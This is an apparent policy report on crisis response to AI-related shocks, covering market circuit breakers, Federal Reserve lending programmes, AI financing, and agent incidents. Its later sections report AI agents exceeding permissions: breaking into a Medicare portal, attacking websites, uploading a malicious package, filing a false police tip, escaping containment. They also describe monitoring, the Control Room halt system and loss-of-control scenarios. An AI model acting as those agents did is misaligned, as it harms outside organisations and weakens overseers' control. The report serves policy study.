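The largest gap in the playbook is at the point where criminals first reach their victims. In Britain, 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text, but only payment firms have to refund victims. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, which would benefit its members. Singapore has gone further in regulating these companies. In August 2026, it issued stricter anti-scam codes for large messaging, social media and shopping services, and its government has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that break them.

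## Market disruptions and the tools left by earlier financial crises

Fraud usually hurts one victim at a time, but a failure in a financial market can reach everyone who owns shares within minutes. AI could contribute to market trouble in two ways. Trading programs could malfunction and push prices far from any sensible value, or investors could decide that AI companies are worth much less than they thought and stop lending to them. A trading failure can be over before anyone understands it, while a collapse in the value of AI companies could last for years. Governments have tools from earlier crises for both problems, but the tools have little in common.

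### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the main indexes were down more than 4% when they fell a further 5–6% in minutes, according to the official report that TraderPlanet quotes. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) by SIFMA, a trade association for US securities firms. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, so selling it is a quick way to protect against a fall in shares.

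The firm used a program to sell the contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. This spreads out a large sale in a calm market, but volume also jumps in a panic. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-speed trading firms rapidly passed contracts among themselves, trading about 140,000 while reducing their combined holdings by only about 2,000. The higher volume made the program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

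By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price stabilised.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Some traders had bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares to profit from the difference. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn, in some cases because their systems paused automatically. The few orders left included "stub quotes", placeholder prices as extreme as a penny or $100,000, which dealers posted to meet a duty to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away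 from their levels a few minutes earlier, and at one point about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The trading programs involved in the Flash Crash followed simple rules and were not AI in today's sense. The crash is still a close precedent for an AI trading failure, because the programs reacted to one another in a way none of their operators intended.

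US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash. In 2015, prosecutors added another suspected cause when they charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The exchange's five-second trading pause did not depend on knowing the cause, just as the FAA could ground planes in November 2026 before anyone had diagnosed the problem with its network.

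### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges adopted one for the whole stock market after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell about 22% in a day. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash that year did not quite reach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, approved tighter thresholds in 2012. Trading now halts when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, so a fall like the one in 2010 would trigger a halt.

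Suppose the index closed yesterday at 6,000. A 7% fall is 420 points, so the first halt comes at 5,580.

| Level | Fall | Index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

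Declines are always measured from the previous day's close, not from the price at which trading resumes. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day, so if trading resumes at 5,580 and the index falls to 5,300, trading continues until the index reaches 5,220. The exception after 3:25 p.m. lets the market close as usual at 4 p.m.

In June 2010, exchanges also began pausing trading in individual stocks after sudden price moves. A more precise system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, replaced those pauses starting in 2013. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100 and the band is 5%, the share can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. In November 2010, the SEC also banned stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at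 a penny, which dealers had used to meet their duty to quote.

Before 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading only once, in October 1997. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date | When the index fell 7% | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | First hour | −7.6% |
| 12 March | First hour | −9.5% |
| 16 March | First hour | −12.0% |
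| 18 March | Around midday | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than when the halt began. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less in a pandemic, so these declines don't show that the halts failed. A circuit breaker gives people time to check their information and find buyers, but it can't make a business more valuable. SIFMA judged that the halts worked, since trading resumed smoothly and no exchange had an outage at the height of the turmoil. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

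### The objection from machine speed

Critics of the transfer claim can argue that an AI incident might do its damage before anyone can respond. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that highly capable systems operating beyond human oversight could make damaging decisions in finance "quickly and at scale". A crisis playbook that starts with a duty manager reading an alert would be too slow to prevent that damage. In the Flash Crash, the steepest fall in E-minis took less than five minutes.

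A crisis playbook can leave the first step to a machine. Soon after the crash, Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates US futures markets, asked for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly stop trading and let markets restore order (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). People choose the threshold for stopping trading when markets are calm, a computer applies it, and people then use the pause to work out what is happening.

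For stock exchanges, this reply is convincing. The trigger is a price that everyone can see, one exchange can signal a halt to the others, and a 15-minute pause does little harm. But choosing the right thresholds is difficult. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit both limits and shut within half an hour of opening. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the second halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the rule the next day. The US thresholds are further apart, which leaves more room for trading to settle after the first halt.

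Large parts of the financial system have no circuit breakers. The US stock market has them, but they apply only during normal trading hours. Dealers in US government bonds and in currencies trade directly with one another, and no single authority automatically stops the whole market when prices jump. On 15 October 2014, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded in about 12 minutes with no obvious news. Bank deposits have no circuit breaker either. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

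Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments and companies to invest in circuit breakers for AI models and procedures for shutting a model down. Choosing a trigger is harder for AI than for markets, because no single number shows that an AI system is doing harm the way a share index shows a crash. Stopping a model may also come too late, because some harms, such as the disclosure of a secret, can't be undone the way the exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May 2010. Automatic rules therefore answer the objection about machine speed only where someone can measure the danger and a brief stop is possible and safe.

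### Common models and AI trading

A circuit breaker also doesn't address why everyone sells at once. If many firms rely on the same AI model, or on models trained on the same data, they may reach the same conclusion at the same moment. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of such herding in April 2025. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

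There is little evidence that either of these has happened. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little empirical evidence so far that AI makes firms trade alike in ways that affect markets. It mentions a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. That suggests that enough investors use the chatbot for outages to affect trading, but not that they all follow the same advice.

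The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities have looked. The FSB received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few respondents collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected any AI monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. There are no direct measures of how AI models interact in a market, so the FSB suggests substitutes, such as counting how many firms use each popular model. Regulators could use such a count to see whether firms have become too alike, but they couldn't detect a twenty-minute crash with an annual survey.

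Dependence on common models also creates a risk of ordinary outages. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and when they interact. The Bank thinks AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

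### How the Federal Reserve reused its 2008 programmes

A 15-minute trading halt does not help a company that cannot borrow for a month. Central banks have lending programmes for that problem, and the US Federal Reserve's experience in March 2020 is unusually direct evidence that tools from one crisis can transfer to another.

Large companies often pay wages and suppliers with money from commercial paper, short-term debt that they replace as it comes due. Money market funds buy much of it with savers' cash. If savers all withdraw at once, the funds stop buying, and even a profitable company may be unable to replace its debt. This happened in September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Federal Reserve responded with emergency programmes that lent against assets or bought debt when private investors would not.

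The pandemic produced the same rush for cash as the 2008 crisis, although it had nothing to do with the bad mortgages behind that crisis. Within a week, the Federal Reserve announced new versions of four old programmes.

| Programme | First announced | Revived | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to large securities dealers (Primary Dealer Credit Facility) | 16 March 2008 | 17 March 2020 | Loans of up to 90 days instead of overnight |
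| Purchases of commercial paper (Commercial Paper Funding Facility) | 7 October 2008 | 17 March 2020 | Soon extended to short-term debt of states and cities |
| Support for money market funds (Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility) | 19 September 2008, under another name | 18 March 2020 | Accepted many more types of asset |
| Support for consumer and business loans (Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility) | 25 November 2008 | 23 March 2020 | Later extended to some loans to heavily indebted companies |

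In 2008, the Federal Reserve could use its emergency powers to rescue a single company, as it did with the insurer AIG. In 2010, Congress limited those powers to programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, barred loans to insolvent firms and required the treasury secretary's approval. In 2020, the Treasury also agreed to absorb the first losses on several of the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes, typically committing $10 billion to each. These changes do little to weaken the claim that past crisis lessons transfer, because the Federal Reserve remained in charge and its basic methods stayed the same.

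Reusing tools from 2008 saved time in 2020. The Federal Reserve announced its commercial paper programme three weeks after Lehman failed in 2008, but only eight days after the first circuit-breaker halt in 2020. Securities dealers could borrow from the Fed three days later. By contrast, the Main Street Lending Program, a new scheme for medium-sized businesses, took from March until July to start buying loans. It supported about $17.5 billion of lending out of a possible $600 billion.

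The comparison is not entirely fair, because lending to thousands of ordinary businesses is harder than lending to a few dozen dealers. Reusing a programme was not always fast either. The one for consumer and business loans took about four months to make its first loans in 2009 and still took three in 2020. A new programme could also work well. The Federal Reserve did not buy ordinary companies' bonds in the 2008 crisis, but after it promised to do so on 23 March 2020, borrowing became easier for companies weeks before it bought any. Investors evidently cared about its willingness and ability to spend as well as its experience.

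### Borrowing by AI companies

A collapse in AI company shares would not strictly be an AI shock, because the cause would be investors' wrong forecasts rather than a failing AI system. It would still be a market disruption centred on AI, and officials have grown steadily more worried about it.

In December 2025, the Bank of England judged that the prices of many risky assets, particularly shares in AI companies, were "materially stretched" (Commons, 2025, *BOE Sees Increased Financial Stability Risks*). The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* included the more reassuring view that, unlike the dotcom companies of the late 1990s, the big AI companies already had positive cash flow and were not "created on hope".

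Attention then shifted from share prices to debt. In July 2026, the Bank found that investors were borrowing much more to buy shares, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest financial stability report* (2026). The following month, the FSB warned in a press release (2026) that this borrowing, combined with high prices and optimism about AI, could amplify a fall in the market. Andrew Bailey is both governor of the Bank and chair of the FSB, so the two bodies' warnings are not fully independent.

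The AI companies have been borrowing too. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to more than double their bond sales for AI in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) also reports the Bank's estimate that the technology companies' debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

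Many of the commitments do not appear as debt on a balance sheet. A technology company may set up a separate entity that borrows money to build a data centre, then promise to rent the building for many years or to cover some of the entity's losses. The entity owes the money, but its lenders are relying on the technology company's promise. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted about $3 trillion of such leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the wider group of businesses that finance, build and power AI computing. That figure includes loans to healthy technology companies and electricity suppliers, so it is not a forecast of losses.

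Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, notes that such financing makes real demand hard to judge. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links that warning to the rapid move towards debt. The comparison with subprime mortgages matters because losses on borrowed money spread further than losses on shares. If a large borrower defaults, its lenders may be unable to pay their own debts, whereas the owner of a worthless share loses only the price paid for it.

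The Bank of England's November report calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. Companies on the Nasdaq, where many technology firms list their shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before the report, then recovered part of it. Some hedge funds made the moves worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The Bank nevertheless found that spillovers to other markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had held up. This is fairly encouraging, although a deeper or longer fall would be a harder test.

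### What the old tools cannot fix

Circuit breakers and emergency loans cannot make a bad investment good. If customers never pay enough to justify the data centres, the owners have lost their money, and a loan only lets them put off admitting it. Such losses can build over years. In the dotcom crash, the Nasdaq index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and it did not regain its old peak until 2015. A circuit breaker may never trigger in such a decline. An index that falls 2% a day for ten days loses 18%, but no single day's fall is large enough to halt trading.

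The Federal Reserve also has less freedom than its record in 2020 suggests. It cannot rescue a single failing AI company or chipmaker the way it rescued AIG. If investors stopped buying AI companies' bonds, the programme it created in March 2020 would help most, but Congress later restricted the Treasury's power to back a copy of it. Other countries have gaps as well. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that an FSB review found shortcomings in the public funds meant to support a failing bank while authorities reorganise or close it.

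Economic conditions may matter even more. In March 2020, inflation was low, so the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates almost to zero and buy bonds on a huge scale. In November 2026, by contrast, the Bank of England said that expensive energy was adding to inflation, government borrowing costs were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and rising public debt was leaving governments less able to respond to a shock. A central bank could still run the same programmes in these conditions, but large-scale support might conflict with its efforts to control inflation.

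Emergency lending is also the wrong remedy for a technical failure. Central banks can lend to a bank whose depositors are leaving, but Chase's customers in November 2026 needed the bank's software to work again. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that AI could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across markets. He asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

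## AI agents that exceed their instructions, and the step to loss of control

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps on its own, for example by searching websites, running code and filling in forms. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. The agents were working on tasks their developers had set and exceeded their permissions without orders from any criminal or foreign state.

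Such an incident looks much like any other break-in to the breached organisation. Its staff can follow the ordinary breach playbook, which is to detect the intrusion, contain it, notify the people affected and repair the weakness. Unusually, the company behind the AI agent has records of what the agent did and good reasons to help.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government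 released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
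| By 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion, since its investigation began with the email. By then there was probably no agent left to stop, but the weakness had stayed open for 12 weeks, and anyone else could have found it.

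The notification also went wrong in a way that a breach playbook would have prevented. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an address where members of the public report flaws. That address is suitable for a researcher who has found a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already broken in, and news of a break-in should reach someone who can act the same night. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia and the rest of the government then took several more days to pass the news upwards, though that delay was short compared with OpenAI's 83 days. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

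The known damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of some internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent had opened public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been involved.

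Most of the failures here came from poor preparation. The fact that the intruder was an AI did not prevent OpenAI from telephoning the agency in August. The playbook does need one new step, in which the developer searches its own records for victims who may not know they are victims. This is a modest change, and whether the law should set a deadline for the search is part of the wider question of reporting duties.

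### Anthropic's test failures and the false police tip

In a similar search, Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did during a run) and found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave it a real connection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

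The false briefing does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic rewrote parts of one transcript to make the signs of a real target harder to miss, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, did not work with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is judging its own product, although it published the transcript so that others could check the analysis.

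Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described a second group of incidents. In both tests and the company's daily work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

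In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, detecting and reporting the incident took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". A false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, so it was partly luck that the damage was small. But police forces have always received hoaxes and mistaken tips, and they check a tip before acting on it, whoever sent it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence, placed where the harm would occur.

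To contain the problem, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This resembles the FAA's decision to hold every plane on the ground before anyone knew the cause. But tests without the internet are less like real use, so they may reveal less about how a model will behave once deployed.

As a longer-term fix, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to probe or leave its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent tests run inside its own containment tools. It found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but no case of a model breaking out or compromising an outside system. Blocking an action beforehand is much better than finding it in a transcript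 two months later, as long as the program recognises the action as a problem.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's most serious disclosed incident came to light in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats this as a cybersecurity incident and proposes to learn from it by strengthening monitoring, security and incident response. On this point, OpenAI agrees with those who think past lessons transfer.

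The company's first response was to contain the problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that it immediately barred its leading models from research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

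Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The August rules extended the coverage and set time limits. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An engineer who is unsure therefore has to stop the run, which is the right default. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

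On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents and began a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. On 25 September, it said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. In one, an agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the evaluation group Transluce thought OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. None of these cases appears to have exposed non-public data.

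Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had paused training again. The immediate cause was a different incident on 20 September, when an internal research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. The pause lasted until 1 October. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has trained its leading models without live internet access and continually tested the containment with its strongest models.

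These pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI decided when it had done enough to start again. Whether a government should be able to order a shutdown is a separate question about emergency powers.

### How the central halt system works

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping models. Every research job that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing, connects to it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

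凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI can stop a model in training that does something alarming. A monitor detects the behaviour and, depending on the risk, either alerts a person or pauses the job itself. To stop the job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. A model produces its output through a long series of requests to the company's computers, which check whether the job still has permission and refuse its next request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the computers use a temporary copy of the permissions instead of looking up each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

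If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests that depend on it until it is working again. Railways have used the same principle since the nineteenth century, with brakes that need air pressure to stay off, so a broken hose stops the train. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's leading models, and the company is extending it to other research.

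This is an impressive containment tool to build after a kill switch failed, but the 35 seconds begin only once a person or program has decided to stop the job. Under the August rules, that decision could take up to an hour if the case went to human reviewers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI needed 54 days just to record what had happened, so a faster halt would have made no difference. Control Room also only stops a model from producing output on OpenAI's own research computers. It cannot take back an email the model has already sent or stop a copy running on somebody else's machines.

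### Why critics treat loss of control as a different crisis

Loss of control occurs when an agent exceeds its instructions and its operators cannot reliably stop or correct it. By the companies' own accounts, none of the 2026 incidents went that far. The failure of 20 September came closest, but OpenAI was still able to pause training.

*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, argues that loss of control needs its own response plans. It covers only that danger and outlines how to start planning for it. This position is narrower and more practical than the claim that no past lessons apply. If planning for loss of control is worthwhile at all, the basic parts of a crisis playbook still have some use.

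An example from Mengesha and colleagues helps to show where ordinary crisis plans run into difficulty. An AI company's powerful, unreleased model copies itself to rented computers in a commercial data centre. Planners want to know who would detect this, which government agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to have the computers shut down.

In an ordinary breach, a technician disconnects the infected machine. When a model has gone missing, the machine it runs on belongs to a cloud company, possibly in another country, that may see only a paying customer. A human intruder has to sleep, may fear prison and usually wants something specific, such as money. Responders could not assume any of this about a model. They would also have to wonder whether they could trust the AI tools they normally use to search for intruders, especially if the missing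 model had helped build them.

Critics worry about detection as much as containment. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases were slow, but the records were available once someone looked. A more capable system might behave well whenever it was likely to be checked, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence of how it behaved the rest of the time.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some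 examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review is reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years. If limited ability is keeping the risk low, that protection shrinks each time the models improve, and companies are spending money to improve them. Safeguards, if they were the reason, might keep working with the next model. A crisis planner can therefore reasonably treat today's agent incidents as a kind of security breach without assuming that the same will be true in three years.

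### The objection from irreversible outcomes

The last step of a crisis playbook is to review what happened and do better next time, as CrowdStrike did after its faulty update. Playbooks are good largely because people have used them, failed, and then corrected them.

Critics object that nobody could learn from some losses of control. If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, or took over the institutions that would have to correct it, nobody could review the failure and prepare for the next one. The response plan would have to work the first time it was used in a real case. On this view, it matters little that existing playbooks can handle hundreds of small incidents, because a single failure of this kind could outweigh all of them.

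The objection is right about how much depends on learning from failure, but that does not make loss of control unique. Nobody can undo a death or make a published secret private again, and engineers have long worked with systems whose first serious failure would be unacceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, they put more effort into showing beforehand that a system is safe. They write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptably low.

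OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, proposes borrowing this method. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their leading models. It also admits that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, knows how a wing bends before building the next one. So a past lesson does transfer to irreversible dangers, but it comes from accident prevention, and AI developers do not yet know how to apply it fully.

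Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that catastrophic misalignment is speculative and that a dangerous system would face many layers of defence. Even if it got past its operators' controls, it would need money, computers and people's cooperation to do much in the world.

The 2026 incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since they roughly fit the pattern of small, early failures the two expect. The agents made their mistakes mainly in tests, the known damage was mostly slight, and the companies tightened their controls afterwards. It is also significant that an AI company stopped its most valuable work twice in one summer and autumn.

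The same incidents suggest that the layers are weaker than the reply assumes. In August, OpenAI described how it was isolating its research models from the internet so that a single compromise would not be enough to let them out. A research model gained limited internet access 33 days later. Layers also protect much less when they share a weakness. Three defences that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but can do so as often as one time in ten if the same mistake defeats all three. One source of error produced several failures when Anthropic's four models all reached the internet in tests built by the same outside partner.

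The word "speculative" also applies to less than it did in 2025. There are now documented cases of agents breaking into systems without permission. The further step, to a system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can stop, is still speculative. There is no direct evidence of it, and METR's review suggests that current models could not take that step. But METR also doubted that the available methods would give a warning, so the absence of evidence is only weak reassurance.

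### The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is one of the few systematic attempts to assess whether a government could respond to a loss of control with what it already has. The team wanted a method that did not depend on predicting which crisis would come, so it started from a wide range of scenarios and worked out what a government would need to do in each.

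The team built the scenarios from yes-or-no distinctions. For loss of control, it asked whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. These three distinctions give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fitted. It did the same for cyberattacks, biological attacks and concentration of power, with somewhat different distinctions, and ended up with 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

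The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For every pair of scenario and capability, the raters asked three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates.

| Gate | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? |
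| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it? |

They also scored how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others, each on a scale of one to three.

A rater might assess whether cutting off computing power would work against the model that copied itself to rented computers. The capability is applicable because the model needs computers to run. It is necessary if no other action would stop the model. It is not deployable if officials have no legal power over the cloud company and do not know whom to call there. The government must prepare a capability with these ratings in advance. A cyberattack on hospitals might get a different answer at the second gate, because many countries already have a response team on duty. These ratings are invented, but they follow the paper's rules.

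The team found that all four kinds of crisis require a similarly wide range of capabilities but differ in how much a government could improvise. The paper measures the gap between what the scenarios require and what a government could supply without preparation.

| Kind of crisis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack using AI | 38% |
| Cyberattack using AI | 36% |

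Existing crisis arrangements therefore cover much more of the cyber and biological scenarios than of a loss of control, which is consistent with experience of software flaws and ordinary breaches. Capabilities that involve private AI infrastructure, such as data centres and the models themselves, tended to be the hardest to improvise.

The team also found that the most demanding loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated, while the biological scenarios depended on only a few. A response that needs many capabilities at once is more likely to fail. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of getting each capability right, and the chances are independent. It would get all three out of three right about 73% of the time, but all 12 out of 12 only about 28% of the time. The true difference is probably smaller, because a well-run government tends to be good at several things,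 so the chances are not really independent. The team concludes that a government with most of the necessary capabilities may be hardly better off than one with none.

The team found only four demands in existential scenarios that were absent from catastrophic ones: containment of computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. The catastrophic scenarios already required communication, coordination and leadership. This fits the disaster researchers' view that response demands carry over more reliably than hazard demands.

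The numbers deserve little weight on their own. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used its own members as raters rather than outside experts. They had to guess how well a government would perform in situations no government has faced. A different team could have chosen different scenarios and found different gaps. "Up to 12" describes the most demanding scenario, not a typical one. On the other hand, rating the remaining 52 capabilities could only add to the number a scenario needs. The team presents the paper mainly as a demonstration of a method.

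People who expect AI to progress slowly, as a normal technology, have a further reason for caution, because they can accept every rating in the pilot and still think that most of its scenarios will never arise. The team checked how well its scenarios fitted each of five possible worlds for 2030 described by the British government. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the worlds, but the fit with the one called Slow Burn was only 14%, and the collection as a whole fitted a world of rapid take-off much better.

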